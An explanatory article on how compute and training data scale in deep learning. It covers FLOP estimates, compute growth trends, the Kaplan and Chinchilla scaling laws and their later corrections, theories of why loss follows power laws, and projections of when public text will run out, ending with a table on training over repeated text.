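# The role of scale in deep learning progress: what compute and data explain, and what they do not

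## Compute, data and the claim that scale drives progress

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers in them. Since about 2012 it has produced most of the well-known advances in artificial intelligence, from image recognition to chatbots. Over the same period, developers built larger networks and trained them with far more computation on far more data. Researchers call all of this scale, and many think it is the main reason the systems got better. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, wrote in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that the story "is dominated by scale". That claim can mean at least three different things, and whether it is right depends on which one is meant.

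### What training does

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257. The network multiplies and adds to get from input to output, and the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. A new network's parameters are random, so its predictions are useless.

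Training changes the parameters a little at a time. The computer runs a batch of text through the network and compares the resulting probabilities with the tokens that came next. For each parameter, it works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made those tokens more probable, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction. It then moves on to the next batch. Kaplan and colleagues usually repeated this cycle 250,000 times, with about half a million tokens in each batch.

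This stage is called pretraining when the text is a large, general body of writing. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and the data can run to trillions of tokens. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. They test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, from anatomy to law.

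### What loss measures

Most of the evidence about scale concerns loss, the score used in pretraining, rather than benchmarks. Suppose a model receives the word "Paris" and the text continues "is the capital of France". The loss on each actual token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, without the minus sign. The probabilities below are invented, but the calculation is the real one.

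| Actual next token | Model's probability | Loss on this token |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| capital | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| France | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The five losses add up to 5.63, so the average is 1.13. The loss would be zero if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1, and 10.8 if it spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which is roughly where an untrained network starts. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, so loss is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity here is about 3.1, which means that on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

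A small fall in loss is a bigger improvement than it looks. A fall of 0.1 means that the model gives the typical real token about 10% more probability across the whole test text. That text must be new to the model, because a network can memorise what it trained on. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens for testing. No model will reach zero loss on new text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. This unpredictability sets a floor, and scale or any other change can reduce only the part of the loss above it, called the reducible loss.

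### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate of training compute, and we can derive it by considering one parameter and one token.

On the way from input to output (the forward pass), the computer multiplies the parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations, so a network with N parameters needs about 2N per token. The return trip (the backward pass), which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. Each layer needs two calculations of the same size as before: one for how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, and one for how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layers before it need in turn. That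 makes 4N more, and 6N in total. For D tokens of training text the compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For example, Chinchilla is a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind introduced in 2022 and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule leaves out some computation, chiefly that of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it was small for the models they studied. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, compared the rule's estimate with a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate, which is close enough for nearly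 every purpose here.

Many recent models send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N should count only the parameters used for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active for any one token. With 36 trillion tokens of training data, the rule gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same figure that Epoch AI lists.

The formula also shows that the same number of operations can train a large network on a little text or a smaller network on more text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens of text. It used roughly the same compute as Chinchilla, but Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

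### Where the claim came from

The usual starting point is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest with the help of graphics processors (GPUs), according to Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018). GPUs do many multiplications at once, but machine-learning researchers seldom used them before 2012. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the training compute in two ways. Multiplying the number of cards by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of a third gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations needed to process 1.2 million images 90 times each gives nearly the same figure.

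Neural networks were already decades old when they began to work well. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018) names data availability and computational scale as two of the biggest drivers of this recent progress. People's digital lives had begun to generate huge datasets, and it had only just become practical to train networks large enough to exploit them. Ng illustrated the argument with curves showing how performance changes with more data. An older method such as logistic regression improves for a while and then flattens out, a small neural network does slightly better, and a large one keeps improving. His argument was more careful than the slogan people took from it. He added that the network's architecture also matters, and that with only 20 training examples, the engineer's hand-made features matter more than the choice of algorithm. He described a bigger network and more data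 as among the more reliable ways to improve a system.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the field's history shows "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Sutton recalls that these researchers objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. Go followed the same course twenty years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but success came from search at scale combined with self-play, in which a program learns to estimate how good a position is by playing against itself. Sutton describes similar patterns in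 speech recognition and computer vision. He calls the lesson bitter because built-in knowledge always helps at first and pleases the researcher, but later holds the system back.

The essay provides little evidence, since it relies on four histories that Sutton chose himself and includes no measurements. Sutton compares kinds of method. Some, such as search and learning (his two examples), keep improving with more computation, while others stall, much as logistic regression does in Ng's drawing. The essay is easy to misread, but his argument does not imply that more computation improves every method. Finding a method that scales is itself a research achievement. Even the vision networks he praises for discarding human ideas keep one, convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

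### How fast compute and data have grown

Sutton expected the extra computation to come from Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing. Training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law until about 2012. Since then, developers have increased it much faster than chips have improved.

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first well-known estimate of growth in training compute in 2018. Using 15 systems, they found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, increasing 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program of 2017. In an addendum, OpenAI estimated that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

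In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found slower growth than the 3.4-month figure implied. Across 123 milestone systems, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and every six months after it. They attributed the discrepancy to the small samples in earlier work and to its assumption that all models followed a single trend. From late 2015, a few large companies had trained models with 10 to 100 times the compute of their contemporaries. A line fitted to a few points looked very steep if it ended with those models and almost flat if it began with them, since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to these large models, with a doubling time of about ten months, though they admitted sorting models into the two groups partly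 by intuition.

Later estimates based on more data have settled near the six-month figure. Epoch AI, which several of the same researchers went on to build, found in 2024 that the compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024. Growth at the frontier, meaning the ten largest models at any date, had been faster but slowed to a factor of about 4.2 a year after 2018. On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months and an increase of about 10,000-fold in all. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a billion times AlexNet's compute in under 13 years, also a fivefold increase a year. The record may well be out of date, since the leading laboratories seldom publish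 such numbers.

Training compute rises fivefold a year, and better chips account for the smaller part of that growth. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. The rest of the growth comes from using more chips at once and running them for longer, and so mostly from higher spending.

Datasets have grown nearly as fast as compute. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, and the largest models now train on tens of trillions of words. Its estimates for some landmark language models include both compute and dataset size, which is given in words or tokens depending on what the developer disclosed.

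| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google) | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 1.9 billion |
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 billion |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 370 billion |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 trillion |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.9 trillion |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16 trillion |
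| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 36 trillion |

Training compute rose about 120-fold between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, while parameters little more than doubled, from 175 billion to 405 billion. Nearly all the extra computation went into training on more text. Qwen3 used more than twice as much data as Llama but about an eighth of the compute. Since parameters, data and compute don't rise together evenly, a claim about "scale" should specify which one it means.

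### Three claims under one slogan

When people say that scale drives progress, they may be making any of these claims:

1. If the method stays the same, more scale lowers the loss.
2. Across the history of the field, models with more training compute have scored higher.
3. Compute caused some stated share of the progress, such as two-thirds.

Researchers have tested the claim about a fixed method by experiment. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of one design, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly across the whole range, and with ample data, each doubling of the parameters cut it by about 5%. Because the researchers set the scale themselves, scale was almost certainly the cause. But lower loss does not guarantee any particular gain in usefulness.

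The historical claim rests on observation. Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have", but that may be true even if compute did not cause all of the progress. The models with the most compute are mostly recent ones, which also have better algorithms, cleaner data and more funding. The pattern also has exceptions. Chinchilla beat Gopher on the same compute budget, mostly because it had a better split between parameters and data, and partly because it used an improved optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the other laboratories' improvements in method.

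Compute's contribution is even harder to quantify. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in model scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. Such an estimate depends on how good the models would be if methods had improved and compute had not, which no one can observe. The contributions of methods and compute also do not simply add up. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, first appeared in 2017 as a translation system trained with about 16 times AlexNet's compute, a tiny amount even then. Meta later used about five million times as much to train a descendant, Llama 3.1-405B. Older designs would have used that compute less effectively, and without it the Transformer might have remained just a good translation system. Any percentage credited to compute therefore requires a rule for dividing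 the gains that methods and compute produced together.

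## How loss falls as models, data and compute grow

Researchers can test directly whether scaling up a fixed method lowers the loss. They summarise the results in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to parameters, data or compute. Developers rely on these laws because they can usually afford to train their largest models only once. Researchers also use the laws to estimate how much a given amount of extra compute lowers the loss. These estimates have changed since 2020, partly because the early experiments contained mistakes.

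### How a scaling experiment works

In a scaling experiment, researchers choose one network design, one source of text and one training procedure. They train dozens or hundreds of models this way, varying the number of parameters and tokens, and measure the loss of each. They then fit a curve to the results and extend it to predict the loss of a model much larger than any in the sample. If they can afford it, they train that larger model and check whether its loss matches the prediction.

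The curve is usually a power law, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.5, for example, quadrupling compute halves the loss. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the scaling-law framework as essentially about how to divide compute between parameters and data.

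Researchers in these experiments choose how much compute each model gets, so the results can support a causal claim about compute that a survey of released models cannot. A model trained with ten times the compute of another has the same design and the same source of text, whereas released models that differ in compute may also differ by years of improvements in method.

One weakness is that a fixed recipe may not suit every size equally well. The learning rate, for instance, sets how far each training step moves the parameters. If it suits large networks but not small ones, part of the gap between them will come from bad tuning but look like an effect of scale.

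### The first laws

Theorists had derived power-law learning curves by 1992, but the first large experimental study came from Hestness and colleagues at Baidu in 2017. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four. The exponents ran from about 0.07 to 0.35 depending on the task, so halving the error took from about 7 to about 20,000 times as much data.

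DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Weng's essay, highlights another of their findings, that the exponent depended mostly on the task, while a better network design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Such an improvement is equivalent to multiplying the amount of data by the same factor at every size.

Three years later, Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate laws for parameters, data and compute in language models. Each law applies when the other quantities are plentiful.

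| What grows | Exponent | Fall in total loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

Within wide limits, the shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The models' loss on books and Wikipedia was somewhat higher than on the web pages used for training, but it fell in parallel as the models grew.

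The compute law depends on dividing the compute budget well between model size and training text. The paper found that the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text, stopping well before the model has learned all it can. This advice shaped the next two years, and many of the large models that followed fit the pattern. GPT-3 and Gopher each trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, trained on even fewer.

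### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues returned to the question with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways. In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. With the budget fixed, a larger model must train on less text. Loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models have too few parameters to learn all they could from the text and the largest have trained on too little of it. The size with the lowest loss is the compute-optimal size for that budget.

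The remaining approach was to fit one formula to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite network, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The two penalties add up to the reducible loss. If a developer keeps adding text without enlarging the network, the data penalty shrinks towards zero while the network penalty stays the same.

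All three approaches pointed to a nearly even split, far from the 2020 result.

| Estimate | Best parameters grow as compute to the power | Best tokens grow as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Varying training length | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Gopher's training compute was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets, so predicting the best model size for Gopher's budget required a large extrapolation. The estimates ranged from 40 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the DeepMind team built Chinchilla at the top of that range. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied texts. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and did worse on four. On BIG-bench, a set of 62 other tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%.

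The researchers acknowledged some flaws in the comparison. Chinchilla was trained on so much more text that its training data may have included some of the Pile's test passages, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench. They also had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. Still, a model a quarter of the size did better on almost every task with the same training compute, which is hard to explain if the 2020 advice was right.

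The popular rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from this even split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times has reason to make it smaller and train it on more tokens, because a smaller model costs less to run. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3-235B-A22B on more than 1,600 per active parameter.

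### Why the two papers disagreed

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 leads to very different model sizes over a long extrapolation. With 10,000 times the compute, a developer would build a model about 830 times larger under the 2020 law but 100 times larger under the 2022 law. Both teams had run careful experiments with similar networks, so the disagreement had to come from details of the experiments.

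Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the 2020 experiments had distorted the estimated value of data by using one learning rate schedule length for all models. Training normally ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, and much of the late improvement comes during that reduction. Loss measured partway through a long schedule makes short training look worse than it is, because a run planned to end there would already have lowered its learning rate. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

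Later work found that other details mattered more, including how parameters are counted. A language model has a table with a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N because the trends looked cleaner without it. The omission matters little in a large network such as their 48-layer one, which had about 1.5 billion parameters outside the table and 80 million in it. But in their two-layer network, the table held about 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network only 0.4 million. Leaving out the table therefore makes model size appear to grow 3,750-fold between these two networks, when the full count grows only about 230-fold.

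Pearce and Song tested this explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). Using Chinchilla's law for small models only, and leaving out the embedding table, they recovered an exponent close to the 2020 one. According to DeepTech深科技's summary, Weng concludes that the 2020 law is a local approximation that holds for small models, and that the even split between model size and data applies as models grow.

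In 2024, Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result in new experiments, then made three corrections, one at a time, to arrive at the Chinchilla result. They counted the computation in the network's last layer, which turns its output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. They also shortened the warm-up, the opening phase of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero.

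The 2020 warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than about 80 million parameters would finish training before the warm-up ended. This made small models look worse than they were, so enlarging a model looked like a better use of compute than it was. Porian and colleagues also found that matching the fall in the learning rate to each run's length, which was the DeepMind team's explanation, was not essential.

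Both teams were right that scale lowers loss, but the 2020 team got the best split of compute between model size and data wrong. Its fixed training recipe handicapped small models, and the error was hard to notice because the loss curves were still smooth.

### What ten times the compute buys

Chinchilla's loss formula also needed correction. It put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, well below the estimates from the paper's other two methods. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI read the data points off the paper's graphs, refitted the formula, and found that the original constants described those points poorly. The paper's stated uncertainty was far too small as well. For one exponent, the formula's range was 0.454 to 0.455, while the paper's fixed-budget method gave 0.462 to 0.534.

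According to DeepTech深科技, the fitting program stopped too early. It searches for constants that reduce the error and stops when further steps improve it too little. The team had given it the average error across runs instead of the sum, which made every improvement appear smaller. Rounding to two significant figures in the published paper added to the error.

The refit changed α from 0.34 to about 0.35 and β from 0.28 to about 0.37. With the other constants filled in, the formula is

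L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2085/D^0.3658.

It puts the best model for Gopher's compute budget at about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. That is very close to Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built, and the three approaches now agree.

The formula also shows that too much of Gopher's compute went to parameters. At the best split, shifting a little compute between parameters and data doesn't lower the loss, which means that α times the network penalty equals β times the data penalty. Since α and β are nearly the same, the two penalties should be nearly equal. Chinchilla's are 0.081 for the network and 0.075 for data, while Gopher's are 0.050 and 0.132. As a result, Gopher's reducible loss was 0.182, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla.

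However, loss rises only slightly when a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the best size for its compute budget. A model of half the best size needs about 2.5 times as much text to reach the same loss, which takes only a quarter more compute. Developers can therefore choose smaller models than the rule suggests with little extra compute.

Suppose a developer keeps to the best split as the budget grows. Parameters grow as compute to the power β/(α+β), so the network penalty falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β). The data penalty falls at the same rate. With the rounded exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.35 × 0.37 / 0.72, or 0.18. The calculation below starts from Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP.

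| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 765 billion | 12.6 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000× | 2.5 trillion | 38.6 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. Total loss falls by less than 3% for the first tenfold increase, because most of it is loss that scaling cannot remove. The formula assumes that all the text is new to the model; repeated text lowers the loss by less.

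### Are these returns poor?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the graphs behind the rush to scale have logarithmic axes, which make steep increases in compute look like steady progress. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, or 20 doublings. He regarded such a rapid increase as the mark of a brute-force method. A reply posted on LessWrong, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, takes the essay to mean that progress "will hit a wall fairly quickly" unless something else comes along, such as models that speed up AI research. Ord's own conclusion was milder, since he allowed that the benefits might justify the extra compute.

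Ord's arithmetic is correct, but halving the total loss is a poor measure of scaling. The 2020 formula has no floor because Kaplan and colleagues, who knew that one must exist, saw no sign of it in their data. In the refitted formula, half of Chinchilla's loss would be 0.99, far below the floor of 1.82, so no amount of compute could reach it. Much of the difficulty comes from the unpredictability of the text, so the figure of a million times the compute overstates the method's inefficiency. Ord also noted that Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute flattens on logarithmic axes, and he took this as a sign of even worse scaling. But a formula with a floor produces that flattening even when the reducible part of the loss falls as a perfect power law.

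Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, compared with a million times as much to halve the total loss. GPT-4 used about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3. That increase would have removed slightly more than half of the reducible loss if both models had been compute-optimal and had used the same methods and text, but neither condition held. If compute continues to grow fivefold a year, a 49-fold increase will take about two and a half years.

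The two laws come from different text and different ranges of model size, so the ratio between a million and 49 is not meaningful. The floor is also uncertain, because nobody can measure it directly. The original Chinchilla fit put it at 1.69. That fit gives a total loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, nearly the same as the refit, but treats 0.25 of it as reducible, more than 1.5 times as much as the refit does. Under the original fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

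Ord is right, at least, that returns diminish sharply. The first tenfold increase in the table cuts the loss by 0.053, while the next cuts it by only 0.035 and takes ten times as much compute. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, accepts diminishing returns but argues that the exponent alone does not determine the practical burden. Lu treats the compute in a scaling law as an abstract amount of work, so what a developer pays also depends on how efficiently hardware and software carry it out. That is a fair point about cost, but it does not change the shape of the curve. Whether a fall of 0.053 is large or small depends on what the model can do afterwards, which a loss formula does not measure.

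### Predicting larger runs

The best-known successful prediction is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. According to the company's 2023 technical report, the team trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They fitted a power law with a floor to the results, L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute, and a, b and c are constants. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, they predicted very accurately the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

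That is a much longer extrapolation than DeepMind's, and the team made it in advance. It is strong evidence that a laboratory with a stable method can forecast its own loss. But OpenAI published neither the compute nor the constants, so outsiders cannot reproduce the forecast. Laboratories are also more likely to announce forecasts that worked than ones that failed.

Forecasts of this kind are easy to get wrong. Weng's essay includes an interactive simulation that lets readers change the rounding, noise and range of the data and see how the prediction for a large model changes. According to DeepTech深科技, the simulation is meant to show that small choices in the fitting can lead to completely different plans. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed published scaling laws and found that researchers differ in the equation they fit, how they train the models and how they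 search for the constants. Any of these choices can change the conclusion, and earlier papers disagree on questions such as the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) identified a problem with fitting the loss formula to small models that are all trained at Chinchilla's recommended 20 tokens per parameter, as many researchers now do. If D is always 20N and α and β are almost equal, the network penalty and the data penalty shrink at almost the same rate. Researchers can then estimate the sum of the two penalties but can hardly tell how much each contributes. Many pairs of values for A and B fit about equally well, and they give similar forecasts at 20 tokens per parameter, but those forecasts may be badly wrong at 200, where many developers now train. The problem grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap makes it four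 times worse. The remedy is to include some models trained on far more text than the recommended ratio and some trained on far less, even though these look like a waste of compute.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling*, collected losses from 485 published models and used them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. They found that predictions improved when the fit included losses measured during training as well as final losses. This can hold despite DeepMind's complaint about mid-training readings, because the extra readings can reduce noise overall even if some of them are slightly too high. It also fits Porian and colleagues' finding that the learning-rate schedule mattered less than DeepMind had thought.

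### Why the curve is a power law

A fitted curve gives no reason to expect that it will continue. A theory might, and there are several candidates.

One common idea is that models learn frequent patterns first and rare ones later. Suppose that failing to learn the kth most common pattern adds loss in proportion to 1/k^(1+s), where s is positive. Language has many long-tailed distributions like this. If a model has room for only the n most common patterns, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^s, which is a power law in n. A larger network has room for more patterns, and a larger dataset contains enough examples of rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues worked out a version of this in 2023.

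Bahri and colleagues, in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, relate error to the geometry of the data. If the data effectively vary in d independent directions, the distance from a new example to the nearest of D training examples shrinks as D to the power −1/d. When the network must interpolate between training examples, its error shrinks as some power of that distance. Error therefore falls more slowly with added data when d is large, which may be why progress on complicated data is slow.

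Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* instead explains the loss by the network's internal structure. A language model has to represent many more features of text than it has numbers in each layer, so the features overlap and interfere. Liu finds that this interference adds a term to the loss proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as depth times width squared, so if depth and width grow together, N is proportional to m³ and this term is proportional to N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the refitted α of 0.35. Liu attributes another part of the loss to depth, because the layers mainly reduce error by averaging many rough estimates.

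A theory that predicted an exponent before anyone trained a model would be more convincing than one that explains it afterwards. Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart attempted this in 2026, according to an online overview titled *scaling laws*. Their formula predicts the exponent for data from two statistics of the text, one of which is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer.

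These explanations can be true at the same time, since the loss formula has separate terms for the network and the data. If the exponent for data comes from the statistics of the text, changing the mixture of text could make loss fall faster as data grows. But if the exponent for parameters comes from features crowding into a limited width, better text would not change it, and making loss fall faster as models grow would require a different kind of network.

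## How much data there is, and how much its quality matters

Extra compute lowers the loss most when a developer spends it on both a larger network and more text. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3 × D². The text needed therefore grows as the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, text must grow about 2.2-fold. A developer who runs out of text can still enlarge the network, but by the refitted Chinchilla formula, about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss would remain however large the network became.

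People write new text far more slowly than that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of how much text exists in *Will we run out of data?* They started from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index contains roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

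Epoch AI then assumed that developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text, because much of it is too poor to help a model. It multiplied what was left by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

In 2024 the largest known datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run was forecast to use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. A compute-optimal run of that size would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter as the optimum, the text would run out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

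Such dates have changed before. The 2022 version of the same analysis projected that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can be better than those trained on curated collections, which made much more text usable.

The 2024 forecast still looks reasonable in late 2026. Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the effective stock of 300 trillion. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they will reach the size of that stock in autumn 2027. At Epoch AI's newer estimate of 3.7-fold a year, they will reach it around the end of 2026. Outsiders can't tell how close the leading laboratories are to that limit.

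The amount of compute that would exhaust the stock of data depends heavily on the model size developers choose, since a smaller model trained with the same compute uses more data. A compute-optimal run would exhaust the stock at about 100 times the compute used for Grok 4. But at Qwen3's ratio of more than 1,600 tokens per active parameter, a run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 4 used, would need all of it.

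Other sources of human text would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using private messages and closed social platforms would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and training on them would be a grave breach of users' privacy. Paying people to write new text would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

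### Training on the same text again

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text several times. Each full pass is called an epoch. Most large language models before 2023 trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against more. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested the effect of repeating text with more than 400 training runs on models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In some runs they fixed the amount of text and varied the number of parameters and epochs, and in others they fixed the compute and varied how much of the training text was new.

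They assumed that each repeat of the text is worth slightly less than the one before. Adding up that shrinking series gives the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value. The fit put R* at about 15, so each repeat is worth roughly a fifteenth less than the last. D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. (The paper treats excess parameters in the same way.)

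| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × the dataset |
| 2 | 2.0 × |
| 4 | 3.7 × |
| 16 | 10.5 × |
| 40 | 14.9 × |
| Unlimited | 16 × |

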